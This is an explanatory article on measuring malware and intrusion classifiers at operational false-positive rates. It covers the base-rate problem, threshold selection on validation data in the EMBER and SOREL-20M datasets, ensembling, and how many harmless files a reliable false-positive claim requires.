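# Measuring robust security classifiers at operational false-positive rates

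## Why false alarms set a detector's threshold

A security classifier is a program that decides whether something on a computer or network is malicious. It may examine a file, a phone app, a package in a software repository or a command typed at a prompt. Antivirus products, mail filters and network monitors all contain such classifiers. Many are built with machine learning. Engineers collect examples labeled malicious or harmless, and a training procedure adjusts a model until it separates the two groups.

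Malware authors alter their malware to get past detectors, so researchers have spent years building defenses against evasion. A detector must also leave harmless things alone, and nearly everything it examines is harmless. A detector that flags more is usually harder to evade, but it also interrupts more people who have done nothing wrong. A measure of how well a defense resists evasion therefore means little without the number of false alarms it raised.

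### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors give each item a score, say between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the item is more suspicious. After training, an operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every item that scores above it. The same model can flag many items or almost none, depending on the threshold.

Suppose a detector gives one password stealer a score of 0.71, another 0.58, and the installer for a small tax program 0.62. A threshold of 0.65 catches the first stealer and allows the installer, but misses the second stealer. Lowering the threshold to 0.55 catches both stealers but also blocks the installer. No threshold classifies all three correctly because the installer's score falls between those of the two stealers, and real data always contains some overlap of this kind.

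Two rates describe what a threshold does. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of malicious items that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless items that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it. "TPR at an FPR of 0.1%" is the share of malicious items flagged when the operator sets the threshold so that one harmless item in a thousand triggers an alarm. The target FPR is the rate the operator aims for. The realized FPR is the rate that the same threshold produces on new data, and it can differ from the target.

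Sliding the threshold from the highest score to the lowest gives pairs of FPR and TPR values, and plotting TPR against FPR gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, the ROC AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen malicious item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

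The AUC averages over all thresholds, hardly any of which anyone would use. FPRs below 0.1% occupy only the first thousandth of the horizontal axis, so that region can add at most 0.001 to the area. Two detectors could behave identically at every FPR above 0.1%, while below it one still catches 90% of malware and the other catches none. Their AUCs would differ by 0.0009, which disappears in rounding, although only the first detector is useful to an operator with a strict FPR limit.

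### A million files a day

The TPR and the FPR each look at one kind of item in isolation. Someone who has just received an alarm wants to know something else, namely how likely the alarm is to be real. That is precision, the share of flagged items that are malicious, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all items that are malicious to begin with. With base rate *b*,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b \times \text{TPR}}{b \times \text{TPR} + (1-b) \times \text{FPR}}$$

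Suppose a company's detector examines a million files a day, 100 of them malicious, and catches 90 of those. The false-positive rate determines how many of the 999,900 harmless files also trigger alarms.

| FPR | False alarms a day | Real alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90 | 90% |

At an FPR of 1%, which sounds good, a detector in this company raises 111 false alarms for every real one. Improving detection does little to help. At an FPR of 0.1%, catching all 100 malicious files would raise precision only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the FPR to 0.01% would raise it to 47% with no change in the detection rate.

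The table makes the detector look better than a real one would, because it holds the TPR at 90% in every row. Without retraining, the only way to move a real model from one row to the next is to raise its threshold, which reduces malware detections as well as false alarms. The size of that reduction varies a good deal from model to model and has to be measured.

### The base-rate argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that monitor computer logs for signs of a break-in. It begins with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both the sick and the healthy. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because false positives among the many healthy people far outnumber true positives among the few sick ones. Most people guess a much higher figure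 because they ignore how rare the disease is, an error called the base-rate fallacy.

Axelsson then imagined a small installation with a few tens of workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 20 of the million records are part of an attack. Even a detector that catches all 20 needs an FPR of about 0.001% for two thirds of its alarms to be real. If detection drops from 100% to 70% at that FPR, precision falls only from 66% to 58%. If the FPR rises to 0.1%, precision falls to about 2% even with perfect detection. Counting every ten records as one event, that is 100 false alarms a day against at most two real ones, and Axelsson expected that everyone would ignore the alarms by that point. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detection system.

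The algebra is sound, but two of the inputs are less certain. One is the share of false alarms a person will tolerate. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied on research on control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that operators stop trusting alarms well before half of them are false. The other is the base rate of attempted intrusions, which Axelsson assumed because real figures were hard to get.

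A detector's precision depends heavily on the base rate. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite an estimate that harmless files on a network outnumber malicious ones by about 80 to 1. That makes malware more than a hundred times as common as in the million-file example, and it raises the precision of a detector with a 90% TPR and a 0.1% FPR from 8% to 92%. Even at an FPR of 1%, slightly more than half of the alarms are real. As a rule of thumb, false alarms start to outnumber real ones once the FPR exceeds the base rate times the TPR. No single FPR is therefore low enough for every setting, and a reported precision is hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the share of test items that were malicious.

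This is easy to forget because test sets often contain a far higher proportion of malware than any user encounters. On a test set that is half malware, a detector with a 90% TPR and a 1% FPR has a precision of 99%. In the company above, the same detector has a precision of 0.9%.

### How often security papers got this wrong

Two decades after Axelsson's article, *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) examined how well the field had absorbed the point. Two reviewers checked each of 30 machine-learning papers, chosen from ten years of the four leading security conferences, for ten common pitfalls. A third person settled disagreements, and doubtful cases were decided in the paper's favor.

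Their results separate two mistakes that are easy to confuse. The base-rate fallacy, which here means misreading results by ignoring how rare attacks are, was fully present in 10% of the papers. Unsuitable performance measures were at least partly present in more than half. These measures do not fit the application, for example because they hide a need for few false alarms, so readers cannot draw the right conclusion from the reported numbers.

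Researchers who write such papers are more pessimistic than the reviewers were. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 researchers who wrote the 30 papers, and 49 replied. Of those, 77% agreed that the base-rate fallacy occurs frequently in security research, though people who answer a survey on methodological errors may worry about them more than most. 46% agreed that the fallacy is easy to avoid, which makes its persistence a little surprising.

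Arp and colleagues illustrate the problem with an artificial data set that has one attack for every 100 harmless items. A detector that catches 99% of attacks at an FPR of 1% has an excellent ROC curve, but it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, can be just as misleading. In one experiment, they trained Drebin, an Android malware detector, on harmless apps from the Google Play store and malicious apps from Chinese app markets. When they took the malicious apps from Google Play as well, accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, while the detection rate fell from 96% to 85%. The data had ten harmless apps for each malicious one, so the additional missed malware had little effect on accuracy.

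They recommend reporting precision beside detection, drawing ROC curves only up to a tolerable FPR, and discussing false positives in relation to the number of harmless items. They also warn against tests that shuffle old and new items together, because the model can then learn from files it could not have seen yet. Malware and ordinary software both change over time, which makes older detectors less accurate, a problem called concept drift. A temporal split keeps future files out of training by using older items to train the model and only newer ones to test it.

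In *Malware Bytes*, an article in the National Security Agency journal *The Next Wave*, Holt and Raff (2024), who work on malware detection for the US government, describe how a laboratory result of this sort failed in the field. Around 2012, after reading many papers that reported accuracies above 99%, their team built a similar detector. It got excellent results in the laboratory, but partners who tried it in the field reported that it labeled everything as malware, and they did not want to keep using it. All the harmless training files had come from a clean installation of Windows, so the model had learned to treat any file without Microsoft's copyright notice as malicious. No choice of threshold could have fixed this, and a false-positive rate measured on the same clean installation would not have revealed the problem, because the test files would have had the same flaw as the training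 files.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms interrupt ordinary users. If an antivirus product is slow, or keeps blocking new programs that turn out to be harmless, people have to stop work, sort out the problem and add the program to a list of exceptions. Past a certain point, which Holt and Raff call the "friction ceiling", they remove the product and lose its protection entirely. From early on, vendors have therefore designed their products to produce few false positives.

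Independent testers penalize false alarms for much the same reason. AV-Comparatives' *Malware Protection Test* (2026) tested 20 consumer products in March 2026 on 10,000 recent malicious files and a separate set of clean files. Protection rates ranged from 99.09% to 99.98%, while false alarms ranged from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda, with an average of 14. A product in the best group for protection gets the top award only if it raises ten false alarms or fewer, and more than 40 would drop it to the bottom level. F-Secure and TotalAV blocked the most malware, 9,998 files each, but they also raised 19 false alarms each and were rated one level below Microsoft Defender, which blocked 9,993 files and raised three false alarms.

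Some of these differences seem to come from running the same detector at two settings. F-Secure, TotalAV and Fortect all license Avira's scanning engine. Fortect blocked three fewer malicious files than the other two and raised 10 false alarms to their 19. The threshold may explain only part of this difference. The companion document, AV-Comparatives' *Details of False Alarms* (2026), says products with a common engine can also diverge because of extra signatures and lists of known-good software. More false alarms don't always come with better protection either, since Panda had the most false alarms and nearly the worst protection rate.

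AV-Comparatives does not publish the size of its clean collection, so its counts can be used to rank products but not to calculate a false-positive rate. The *Product Review and Certification Report* (2026) from AV-TEST, another testing institute, states that in May and June 2026 home-user products wrongly detected an average of 2 of 1,223,746 legitimate files during system scans. That is a false-positive rate of about 0.00016%, or one or two false alarms a day at the company with a million files. It would be unfair to hold a research model directly to this figure, because a commercial product supplements its classifier with many other tools, including online lists of software known to be safe. AV-Comparatives notes that false-positive rates can go up when a computer is offline and cannot check those lists. Still, the figure shows the standard a new detector has to meet, with or without such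 help, before it can block files on people's computers.

Counting false alarms also ignores that some do more harm than others. On April 30, 2026, a Microsoft update made Defender identify two root certificates from DigiCert, a large certificate issuer, as a Trojan horse. Computers use root certificates to decide which websites and programs to trust. Underhill (2026), in *Microsoft Defender Bug Triggers False Malware Alerts for DigiCert Certificates*, reports that Defender removed the certificates from some machines and that IT teams had to work out whether there had been a real break-in. An advisory from Azerbaijan's government computer emergency team, *Microsoft Defender mistakenly flags DigiCert Root Certificates as malware*, warned of disruption to secure connections and to checks on signed software. Some users reinstalled their operating systems because they thought attackers had got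 in, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft Defender flags DigiCert root certificates as malware in false positive* (2026). Microsoft confirmed an error in its detection logic and released a corrected update. Writing for DigiCert, Hanspal (2026) said in *Microsoft Defender Incorrectly Flagged DigiCert Root Certificates as Malware* that this update should also restore the missing certificates.

The product in this episode, Defender, had three false alarms in the March test, the second-lowest count of the 20. A faulty update caused the episode, not a threshold set too low, so it is evidence of the harm false alarms do rather than of how often classifiers raise them. It also fits AV-Comparatives' observation that a test on a particular date seldom catches mistakes on very common files, because vendors either have those files on their safe lists or notice and fix the error within days. A low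 count on a clean collection is therefore weak evidence about the risk of a rare error that hits many computers at once. WinFuture's *Safe Link spinnt* (2026) reported another Defender false alarm four months later, when the link checker marked ordinary Google links as malware.

### How many false alarms are tolerable

The answer depends mostly on what happens after the alarm.

If the detector blocks or deletes files automatically, each false alarm does damage before anyone has looked at it. Nguyen and colleagues say the FPR of a production system should be at most 0.1%, and preferably 0.001% or less. They add that the field has no agreed figure, and that published targets range from 0.1% down to 0.00002%, a 5,000-fold difference. Raff and Holt also co-wrote that paper, so its limits and the friction ceiling are one research group's account of practice, not two independent ones. AV-TEST's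 results also support a low limit, though, and are well below even the stricter of the two.

When an analyst must review each alarm before anything happens, a false alarm takes up working time. If a review takes ten minutes, the company with a million files has 1,090 alarms a day at an FPR of 0.1%, enough to keep 23 people busy for a full eight-hour shift. At 0.01% it has 190, enough for four people. The natural limit here is the number of alarms analysts can review per day, and dividing that number by the volume of harmless items gives the tolerable FPR. Existing tools already seem to strain this limit. Nguyen and colleagues cite a survey in which incident response teams complained of "over 50% false positive rates". That figure must be the share of alarms that turn out false, which is one minus precision. Practitioners often call this share a false-positive rate, but it is different from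 the FPR defined above. At an FPR of 0.01%, for example, 53% of the company's alarms are false.

A detector used as a first filter can have a much higher FPR. Large antivirus vendors receive millions of files a day at a central system, and Holt and Raff describe how such a system applies more computationally intensive analyses to smaller and smaller subsets of them. Suppose the million-file company first runs a lightweight detector with an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 90%. That setting was unusable as an alarm, but as a filter it cuts the load on the next stage from a million files to about 10,000 and raises the share of malware among them from 0.01% to 0.9%. A second detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 0.1% would then pass on 81 malicious files and 10 harmless ones. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, which is optimistic because both may well flag the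 same harmless programs. The filter also misses ten malicious files, which never reach the later stages.

Some government work reverses the usual priorities. In a forensic investigation, analysts already presume that malware is on the machine, and Holt and Raff write that missing it is worse than having to check false alarms. Other missions require a judgment on every file, so the useful output is a ranking from most to least suspicious, with no threshold. AUC is a sensible measure of such a ranking, but it is misleading when the detector has to work at one strict threshold.

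### Detection under attack

An evasion attack alters a malicious item so that the detector passes it but the item still works. An altered password stealer, for example, must still steal passwords. With a Windows program, the attacker might append bytes that never run or copy in text from harmless software. Each change shifts the score slightly, and the attack succeeds once the score no longer exceeds the threshold. Arp and colleagues consider testing against such attackers mandatory in security research, and they want the tests to include attackers who know the defense and look for its particular weaknesses. In more than half of the 30 papers they reviewed, the assumptions about attackers were at least partly inadequate.

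The most common defense is adversarial training, in which developers alter malicious items as an attacker would and train the detector on the altered versions, labeled "malicious". If it works, such changes no longer lower an item's score by much. But harmless items that resemble the altered malware may also score higher. If they do, the operator must raise the threshold to keep the FPR where it was, and the detector then misses some ordinary malware it used to catch.

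Papers usually report the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of initially detected malicious items that escape detection after alteration. The ASR therefore excludes malware that the detector missed from the start. An operator cares about detection under attack, the share of all malicious items that the detector still flags after alteration. Calculating this from the ASR requires the clean TPR, the detection rate on malware that nobody has altered to evade the detector.

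Start with *M* malicious items. Before any alteration the detector flags TPR × *M* of them. The attack frees a share of these equal to the ASR, and the rest stay flagged. Dividing by *M* gives

$$\text{detection under attack} \approx \text{clean TPR} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

The relation is approximate because the detector may flag a few altered items that it missed in their original form. An attacker who can test against the detector would leave those items unaltered, and the relation would then be exact.

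Three hypothetical detectors show what the ASR can hide. A and B are different models, and C is A with a lower threshold. The last column assumes a million files a day, as before.

| Detector | FPR | Clean TPR | ASR | Detection under attack | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 95% | 40% | 57% | 1,000 |
| B | 0.1% | 30% | 5% | 28.5% | 1,000 |
| C | 1% | 99% | 10% | 89% | 9,999 |

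B catches half as much malware as A under attack and less than a third as much without an attack, even though it is eight times as robust when measured by ASR alone. Its ASR is low because it flags only the most obvious malware, whose scores are so far above the threshold that small changes cannot bring them below it. In the extreme case, a detector that recognizes a single virus however it is modified, and nothing else, has an ASR of zero.

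C beats A on clean TPR, ASR and detection under attack, but the model is no more robust. Lowering the threshold forces an attacker to push each score further down, so fewer attacks succeed, but the company gets 9,000 more false alarms a day. A paper that compared C with A and left out the FPR column could present the difference as the effect of a defense. To measure what a defense contributes, one has to set both detectors to the same realized FPR, compare detection under attack, and then check how much the defense reduced clean TPR.

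## Setting the threshold on EMBER2018 and SOREL-20M

Comparing two detectors at the same false-positive rate requires many harmless files, because only the few highest-scoring ones determine a strict threshold. Academic researchers long had trouble getting enough of them. Malware circulates freely in research collections, but copyright covers most ordinary software, so a university cannot simply publish a million harmless programs. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) avoided this problem by publishing measurements of the files instead of the files themselves. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), which presents a later dataset, reports more than 600 citations of *EMBER*.

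### Three public datasets

The first EMBER dataset, now known as EMBER2017, describes 1.1 million Windows programs. The training set has 300,000 malicious files, 300,000 harmless ones and 300,000 without labels, and the test set has 100,000 malicious files and 100,000 harmless ones. The dataset gives the month each file first appeared and features such as its size, the Windows functions it calls, how often each byte value occurs and how many web addresses its text contains. A script turns each file's features into a list of 2,351 numbers. Detectors that use such features are static, meaning they judge a file without running it.

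Anderson and Roth split the data by time, testing on files from November and December 2017 and training on earlier ones. They trained a baseline detector with LightGBM, free software for gradient-boosted decision trees, which builds a long series of small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. With default settings, the model reached a ROC AUC of 0.9991, with a TPR of 92.99% at an FPR just under 0.1% and 98.2% at just under 1%. MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes, took ten days to train and did slightly worse, with TPRs of 92.2% and 97.3%. Anderson and Roth described their dataset as relatively "easy" because they had kept only files on which antivirus products largely agreed. In the release announcement, *Introducing Ember*, their employer, Endgame, advised against using the baseline as an antivirus engine.

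EMBER2018, the harder successor, has a million files, including 600,000 labeled training files and 200,000 test files, again half malicious and half harmless. *Towards an Automated Pipeline for Detecting and Classifying Malware through Machine Learning* (Loi, Borile and Ucci, 2021) describes the remaining 200,000 as unlabeled. Elastic, which now maintains the data, says the files were selected to be harder for machine learning to classify, and warns against treating the two years as one continuous series. The abstract of *EMBER Improvements*, a 2019 CAMLIS conference talk, says the new process also removed the worst outliers and reduced duplicates.

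EMBER2017 and EMBER2018 are easy to mix up. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) uses a classifier trained on EMBER2018 but quotes the 92.99% detection rate from EMBER2017 when introducing EMBER. That figure is very weak evidence of how the 2018 classifier performs on 2018 files.

Harang and Rudd (2020) argued in *SOREL-20M* that EMBER was too small to compare detectors reliably at FPRs of 0.1% or lower. The security companies Sophos and ReversingLabs supplied nearly 20 million files collected between January 2017 and April 2019 for the new dataset. The dataset uses the same features as EMBER2018 and adds a validation set, which is kept out of training and used to choose settings such as the threshold. Training files run to November 29, 2018, validation files cover the next six weeks, and test files start on January 12, 2019.

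| | EMBER2017 | EMBER2018 | SOREL-20M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled training files | 600,000 | 600,000 | 12.7 million |
| Harmless validation files | none | none | 1,533,579 |
| Harmless test files | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2,834,441 |
| Malicious test files | 100,000 | 100,000 | 1,360,622 |
| Numbers describing each file | 2,351 | 2,381 | 2,381 |

Harang and Rudd released two baseline detectors, a neural network and a LightGBM model, and trained each five times with different random seeds. Their paper plots ROC curves with the spread across the five runs but has no table of TPRs. The neural network did better, possibly because it also learned to predict what each malicious file does, which LightGBM could not do in their setup.

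### Thresholds taken from the test set

To report a TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, most malware researchers scored the test files, drew the ROC curve and read off the point where the FPR was 0.1%. Nguyen and colleagues pointed out that an operator can't set a deployed detector's threshold this way, because they would need to know in advance which of next month's files are harmless and what scores those files will get. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that all the earlier malware papers they knew of, including the EMBER and SOREL-20M papers, had either made this mistake or not explained how the threshold was chosen.

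They compared TPRs from thresholds set on the test data with TPRs from thresholds set on validation data. The relative difference exceeded 30% in some cases and generally grew as the FPR fell. A 30% relative error could turn a true TPR of 50% into a reported 65%. Their plots show the size of the error but not its sign, so they don't show whether setting thresholds on the test data usually overstated or understated a detector's TPR.

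The SOREL-20M neural network had the smallest errors, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute partly to the amount of data. When they cut its validation set by successive powers of ten, the errors grew and the lowest FPRs became impossible to estimate. They accept computing a whole ROC curve, or its AUC, on test files, but object to picking one point from that curve and presenting it as what an operator would get.

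The valid procedure takes the threshold from files that come before the test:

1. Train the model on the training files.
2. Score the harmless validation files and rank them from highest to lowest.
3. Choose the threshold that leaves the target share of them above it.
4. Fix that threshold and apply it to the test files.
5. Report the TPR on the malicious test files together with the realized FPR on the harmless ones.

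On SOREL-20M, a target false-positive rate of 0.1% allows 1,534 harmless validation files to score above the threshold. Nguyen and colleagues left a safety margin by aiming for nine tenths of every target, so here they allowed about 1,380. EMBER2018 has no validation set, so they used five-fold cross-validation. They divided the training files into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and rotated until every file had a score from a model that had not trained on it.

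A detector can now miss its target FPR, which makes two detectors harder to compare. Nguyen and colleagues therefore combined the TPR and the realized FPR into one score:

$$C = \text{TPR} - \frac{\max(\text{realized FPR} - \text{target FPR},\ 0)}{\text{target FPR}}$$

A detector's score equals its TPR if its FPR stays within the target, and is 0.1 lower if its FPR exceeds the target by a tenth. With a TPR of 90% and a realized FPR of 0.11%, for example, the score is 0.8 if the target was 0.1%, but −9.1 if it was 0.01%.

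This weighting of false alarms against missed malware is somewhat arbitrary and can produce strange rankings. At a target FPR of 0.01%, one EMBER2018 detector flagged nothing and scored 0, while three variants of the same model exceeded the target and scored between −0.2 and −7.6. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the winner is equivalent to having no antivirus installed. The TPR and the realized FPR are more informative separately.

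### Averaging five copies of one model

An ensemble combines the scores of several models. The usual advice is to combine very different models so that their mistakes cancel out, but that can make a detector too slow and large for an antivirus product. Nguyen and colleagues instead averaged the scores of the five copies of each SOREL-20M baseline, which differ only in their random seeds.

On SOREL-20M, replacing a single neural network with an ensemble raised AUC only slightly, from 99.75 to 99.83 on a scale of 100. The gain was larger at FPRs below 0.1%, where the average TPR (the area under that part of the ROC curve divided by its width) rose from 89.9% to 92.7%. Ensembling also raised this average for boosted trees, from 36.4% to 44.6% on SOREL-20M and, with 16 models, from 54.3% to 60.5% on EMBER2018. At an FPR of 0.001%, Nguyen and colleagues report an expected TPR on SOREL-20M of 69%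 for previous methods and 80% for their best approach.

A plausible explanation is that each training run gives unusually high scores to a few harmless files, largely by chance. When the threshold is strict, those few files have a large effect on where it must be set. If the other four models score them lower, their average scores fall and the threshold can be lowered. The drawback is that the detector has to run five models on every file.

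Nguyen and colleagues also adjusted each file's score according to how uncertain the ensemble was about it. Suppose *T* copies give a file probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ of being malicious, with average $\bar{p}$. Let *H*(*p*) be the entropy, which is zero when *p* is 0 or 1 and largest at 0.5. They then computed two kinds of uncertainty:

$$u_{\text{alea}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} H(p_i), \qquad u_{\text{epis}} = H(\bar{p}) - u_{\text{alea}}$$

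The first, aleatoric uncertainty, is high when each copy's own prediction is uncertain. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is high when the copies' predictions differ, which tends to happen with files unlike those in the training data. The simplest adjustment adds a multiple of each uncertainty to the average score, with the multipliers chosen on validation data to give the highest TPR at the target FPR.

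The adjustments produced statistically significant improvements over the plain ensembles, but for the SOREL-20M neural network they raised the TPR by at most 0.7 percentage points. At a target FPR of 0.001%, the plain average had a TPR of 80.2%, and the best adjustment brought it to 80.5%. Nearly all of the gain from 69% to 80% came from averaging. For the boosted trees, however, one adjustment cut the realized FPR from 0.149% to 0.097% at a target of 0.1%, while detection rose slightly.

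### What a stricter threshold costs

These are the results for the plain SOREL-20M ensembles, without any uncertainty adjustment:

| Target FPR | Neural network: TPR | Neural network: realized FPR | Boosted trees: TPR | Boosted trees: realized FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 0.87% | 80.6% | 1.18% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 0.097% | 52.6% | 0.149% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 0.0089% | 23.0% | 0.0043% |
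| 0.001% | 80.2% | 0.00042% | 9.9% | 0.00039% |

The neural network and the boosted trees have close AUCs, 99.8 and 98.4, but at the strictest false-positive target, 0.001%, the neural network detects eight times as much malware. Tightening the target from 1% to 0.001% lowers the neural network's detection rate by 18 percentage points and the boosted trees' by 71, from 81% to 10%.

A more extreme case comes from EMBER2018, where Nguyen and colleagues tested a logistic regression, a simple model that adds up the weights of short byte sequences found in a file. It had the highest accuracy of their three ensembles on that dataset, 94.7%, and a higher AUC than a MalConv variant (98.2 against 97.5). At a target FPR of 1%, it also detected slightly more malware than that variant, 78% against 76%. At a target of 0.1%, it detected none, while the MalConv variant still detected 50%.

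Tied scores could cause a collapse like this. If more than one harmless file in a thousand receives the highest possible score, the only threshold that keeps the FPR at or below 0.1% is one that flags nothing. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, found a similar problem with boosted trees on credit-card fraud, where scores bunched at the top and cut off the ROC curve at an FPR of around 0.1%.

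The EMBER2018 boosted trees had a TPR of 69.5% at a target FPR of 0.1%, far below the 92.99% that Anderson and Roth reported for EMBER2017. The harder selection of files probably explains most of the drop, although the two models also differ. The change in how thresholds are chosen does not explain it. The realized FPR was 0.155%, so a threshold chosen by the old, invalid method, on the test set to give exactly 0.1%, would have been stricter and caught even less malware.

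### Why realized rates miss their targets

Part of the gap between target and realized FPR comes from the deliberate 10% safety margin. In the first three rows of the SOREL-20M table, the neural network's realized FPR was within 8% of the rate Nguyen and colleagues actually aimed for. The boosted trees were much less predictable. Their realized FPR was 0.149% when the aim was 0.09%, and 0.0043% when the aim was 0.009%.

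Chance cannot explain misses that large. About 1,380 harmless validation files scored above the 0.09% threshold, so random variation should move the realized rate by only a few percent, but it came out 66% too high. The more likely cause is concept drift among the harmless files, meaning that those from early 2019 got different scores from those of the preceding weeks. A larger safety margin would have fixed the overshoot at 0.1% but made the undershoot at 0.01% worse.

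On EMBER2018, the threshold for the boosted trees was set for a false-positive rate of 0.9% but produced 1.8%. Cross-validation may be partly responsible. It normally mixes files from all the training months, so the model that scores a file has usually trained on others from the same month. The test files are all newer than the training files, which makes them harder to score, so a threshold chosen by cross-validation can be too low for them. If so, validation files need to come from after the training period, as they do in SOREL-20M, and not just be held out of training.

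### How many harmless files a claim needs

The smallest nonzero FPR that can be measured on a test set is one false alarm divided by the number of harmless files. For EMBER2018 that is 1 in 100,000, or 0.001%. *Reconstructing False Alarm and Detection Rates in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026), which examines intrusion detectors, stresses that this minimum is only the step between possible measured rates and does not indicate how certain a measured rate is.

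The table gives 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence intervals for the FPR a detector would have on an unlimited supply of similar files, assuming it produced exactly the stated FPR on each test set.

| Measured FPR | False alarms, EMBER2018 | 95% interval | False alarms, SOREL-20M | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.94% to 1.06% | 28,344 | 0.99% to 1.01% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 0.081% to 0.122% | 2,834 | 0.096% to 0.104% |
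| 0.01% | 10 | 0.0048% to 0.018% | 283 | 0.0089% to 0.0112% |
| 0.001% | 1 | 0.00003% to 0.0056% | 28 | 0.0007% to 0.0014% |

EMBER2018 is just about adequate for measuring a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At 0.01%, the true rate could be anywhere from half to almost twice the measured one. At 0.001%, the result depends on a single file, and the upper end of the interval is about 200 times the lower end.

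As a rule of thumb, Nguyen and colleagues say that a TPR at a given FPR is unlikely to be accurate if the test set size times that FPR is below 100. Counting only harmless files, this requires 100,000 of them for 0.1%, a million for 0.01% and ten million for 0.001%. Berlin, who works at Cisco, has a more general formula. The 95% interval for a false-positive rate *p* measured on *n* harmless files extends about $2\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ to either side. Setting this equal to *rp*, where *r* is the relative error one will accept, and dropping the factor 1 − *p* because it is close to 1, gives

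$$n \approx \frac{4}{r^2 p}$$

Measuring an FPR of 0.1% to within a quarter of its value takes 64,000 harmless files. Measuring an FPR of 0.001% takes 6.4 million files for the same relative error, or 40 million to get within a tenth of its value. By the same formula, the 100-file rule corresponds to a relative error of 20%.

By this standard, SOREL-20M is too small for its strictest row, since a rate of 0.001% amounts to 28 of its harmless test files. In that row, the neural network raised 12 false alarms and the boosted trees 11. The 95% interval for the neural network's FPR runs from 0.0002% to 0.0007%, so it stayed below 0.001% on files like these, but its exact rate is uncertain. At exactly 0.001%, it would probably have caught somewhat more than 80% of the malware. This uncertainty doesn't change the result of the comparison with the boosted trees, because the two detectors' TPRs are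 70 points apart. Between the last two rows, the neural network's realized FPR fell 21-fold while its TPR fell by ten points, so an error of a factor of two or three in the FPR should shift the TPR by only a few points.

Fewer files are enough if the claim is only that the FPR stays below some limit. Suppose the true rate equals the limit α. The chance that *m* harmless files then produce no false alarm at all is $(1-\alpha)^m$. For 95% confidence this chance must be at most 5%, so the minimum number of files is

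$$m_{\min} = \left\lceil \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)} \right\rceil$$

*Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) uses this formula for factory inspection, where a false-alarm limit of 1% requires at least 299 normal items. By the same formula, a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 harmless files, 0.01% requires 29,956 and 0.001% requires 299,572. EMBER2018 has only 100,000 harmless test files, too few to support a claim of 0.001%. Even if a detector flags none of them, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 0.003%.

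All these calculations treat the files as independent draws from the population the detector will face, which is optimistic. Fifty versions of one installer may all get nearly the same score, so they provide much less evidence than fifty unrelated programs. The formulas also don't account for the kind of drift seen in the boosted trees.

Ranking detectors is a slightly different problem. Harang and Rudd found internally that 3 to 4 million validation files were enough to rank detectors stably and to assess performance at lower FPRs. Patel, Lu and colleagues (2023) say in *Small Effect Sizes in Malware Detection?* that detecting an improvement over a good boosted-tree model takes more than 30 million files. They cite Harang and Rudd for this number, but it does not appear in Harang and Rudd's paper.

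To manage with less data, Patel and colleagues paired EMBER2018's harmless files with malware from 184 families, groups of related malicious programs. They chose training and test families so that a model trained on the first would do poorly on the second. On the hardest split, a boosted-tree model's accuracy dropped from 99.6% to 72.8%, which leaves much more room for a better detector to show an improvement. Harder malware doesn't make the FPR easier to measure, though. Their test sets have 40,000 files, including malware, so an FPR of 0.1% corresponds to fewer than 40 false alarms.

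### Threshold choice in newer work

Researchers still use test labels to tune detectors. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) audited the released code of nine intrusion detectors that track which programs open which files and network connections. Four of them used test labels to make a choice. MAGIC takes its threshold from the test set's precision-recall curve, although the paper that introduced it describes a threshold based on the FPR for harmless activity. Two others use test results to choose which saved version of the model to report. When Moon and colleagues removed that kind of selection in four configurations, a summary score that runs from 0 to 1 fell by 0.16 to 0.33.

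Moon and colleagues' audit also covers a threshold rule that uses no test labels, in which some detectors flag anything that scores above the highest-scoring harmless item in the validation data. If validation and test items come from the same population, a new harmless item exceeds the maximum of *N* harmless validation scores with probability 1/(*N* + 1). The amount of validation data therefore sets the false-positive rate, whether or not anyone intended that rate. It is 0.1% with 999 harmless validation items and would be about 0.00007% with SOREL-20M's 1.5 million. In one experiment, Moon and colleagues kept a trained model and its test scores unchanged but used only part of its validation data, and the median number of false positives rose from 2 to 464.

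Retraining a deployed model usually changes its scores, so the old threshold no longer gives the same FPR. Berlin's method therefore converts each new model's scores to a fixed scale on which 0.5 always corresponds to a target FPR of 0.1% and 0.7 to 0.01%. The conversion needs only harmless examples, which are easier to collect in bulk than new attacks.

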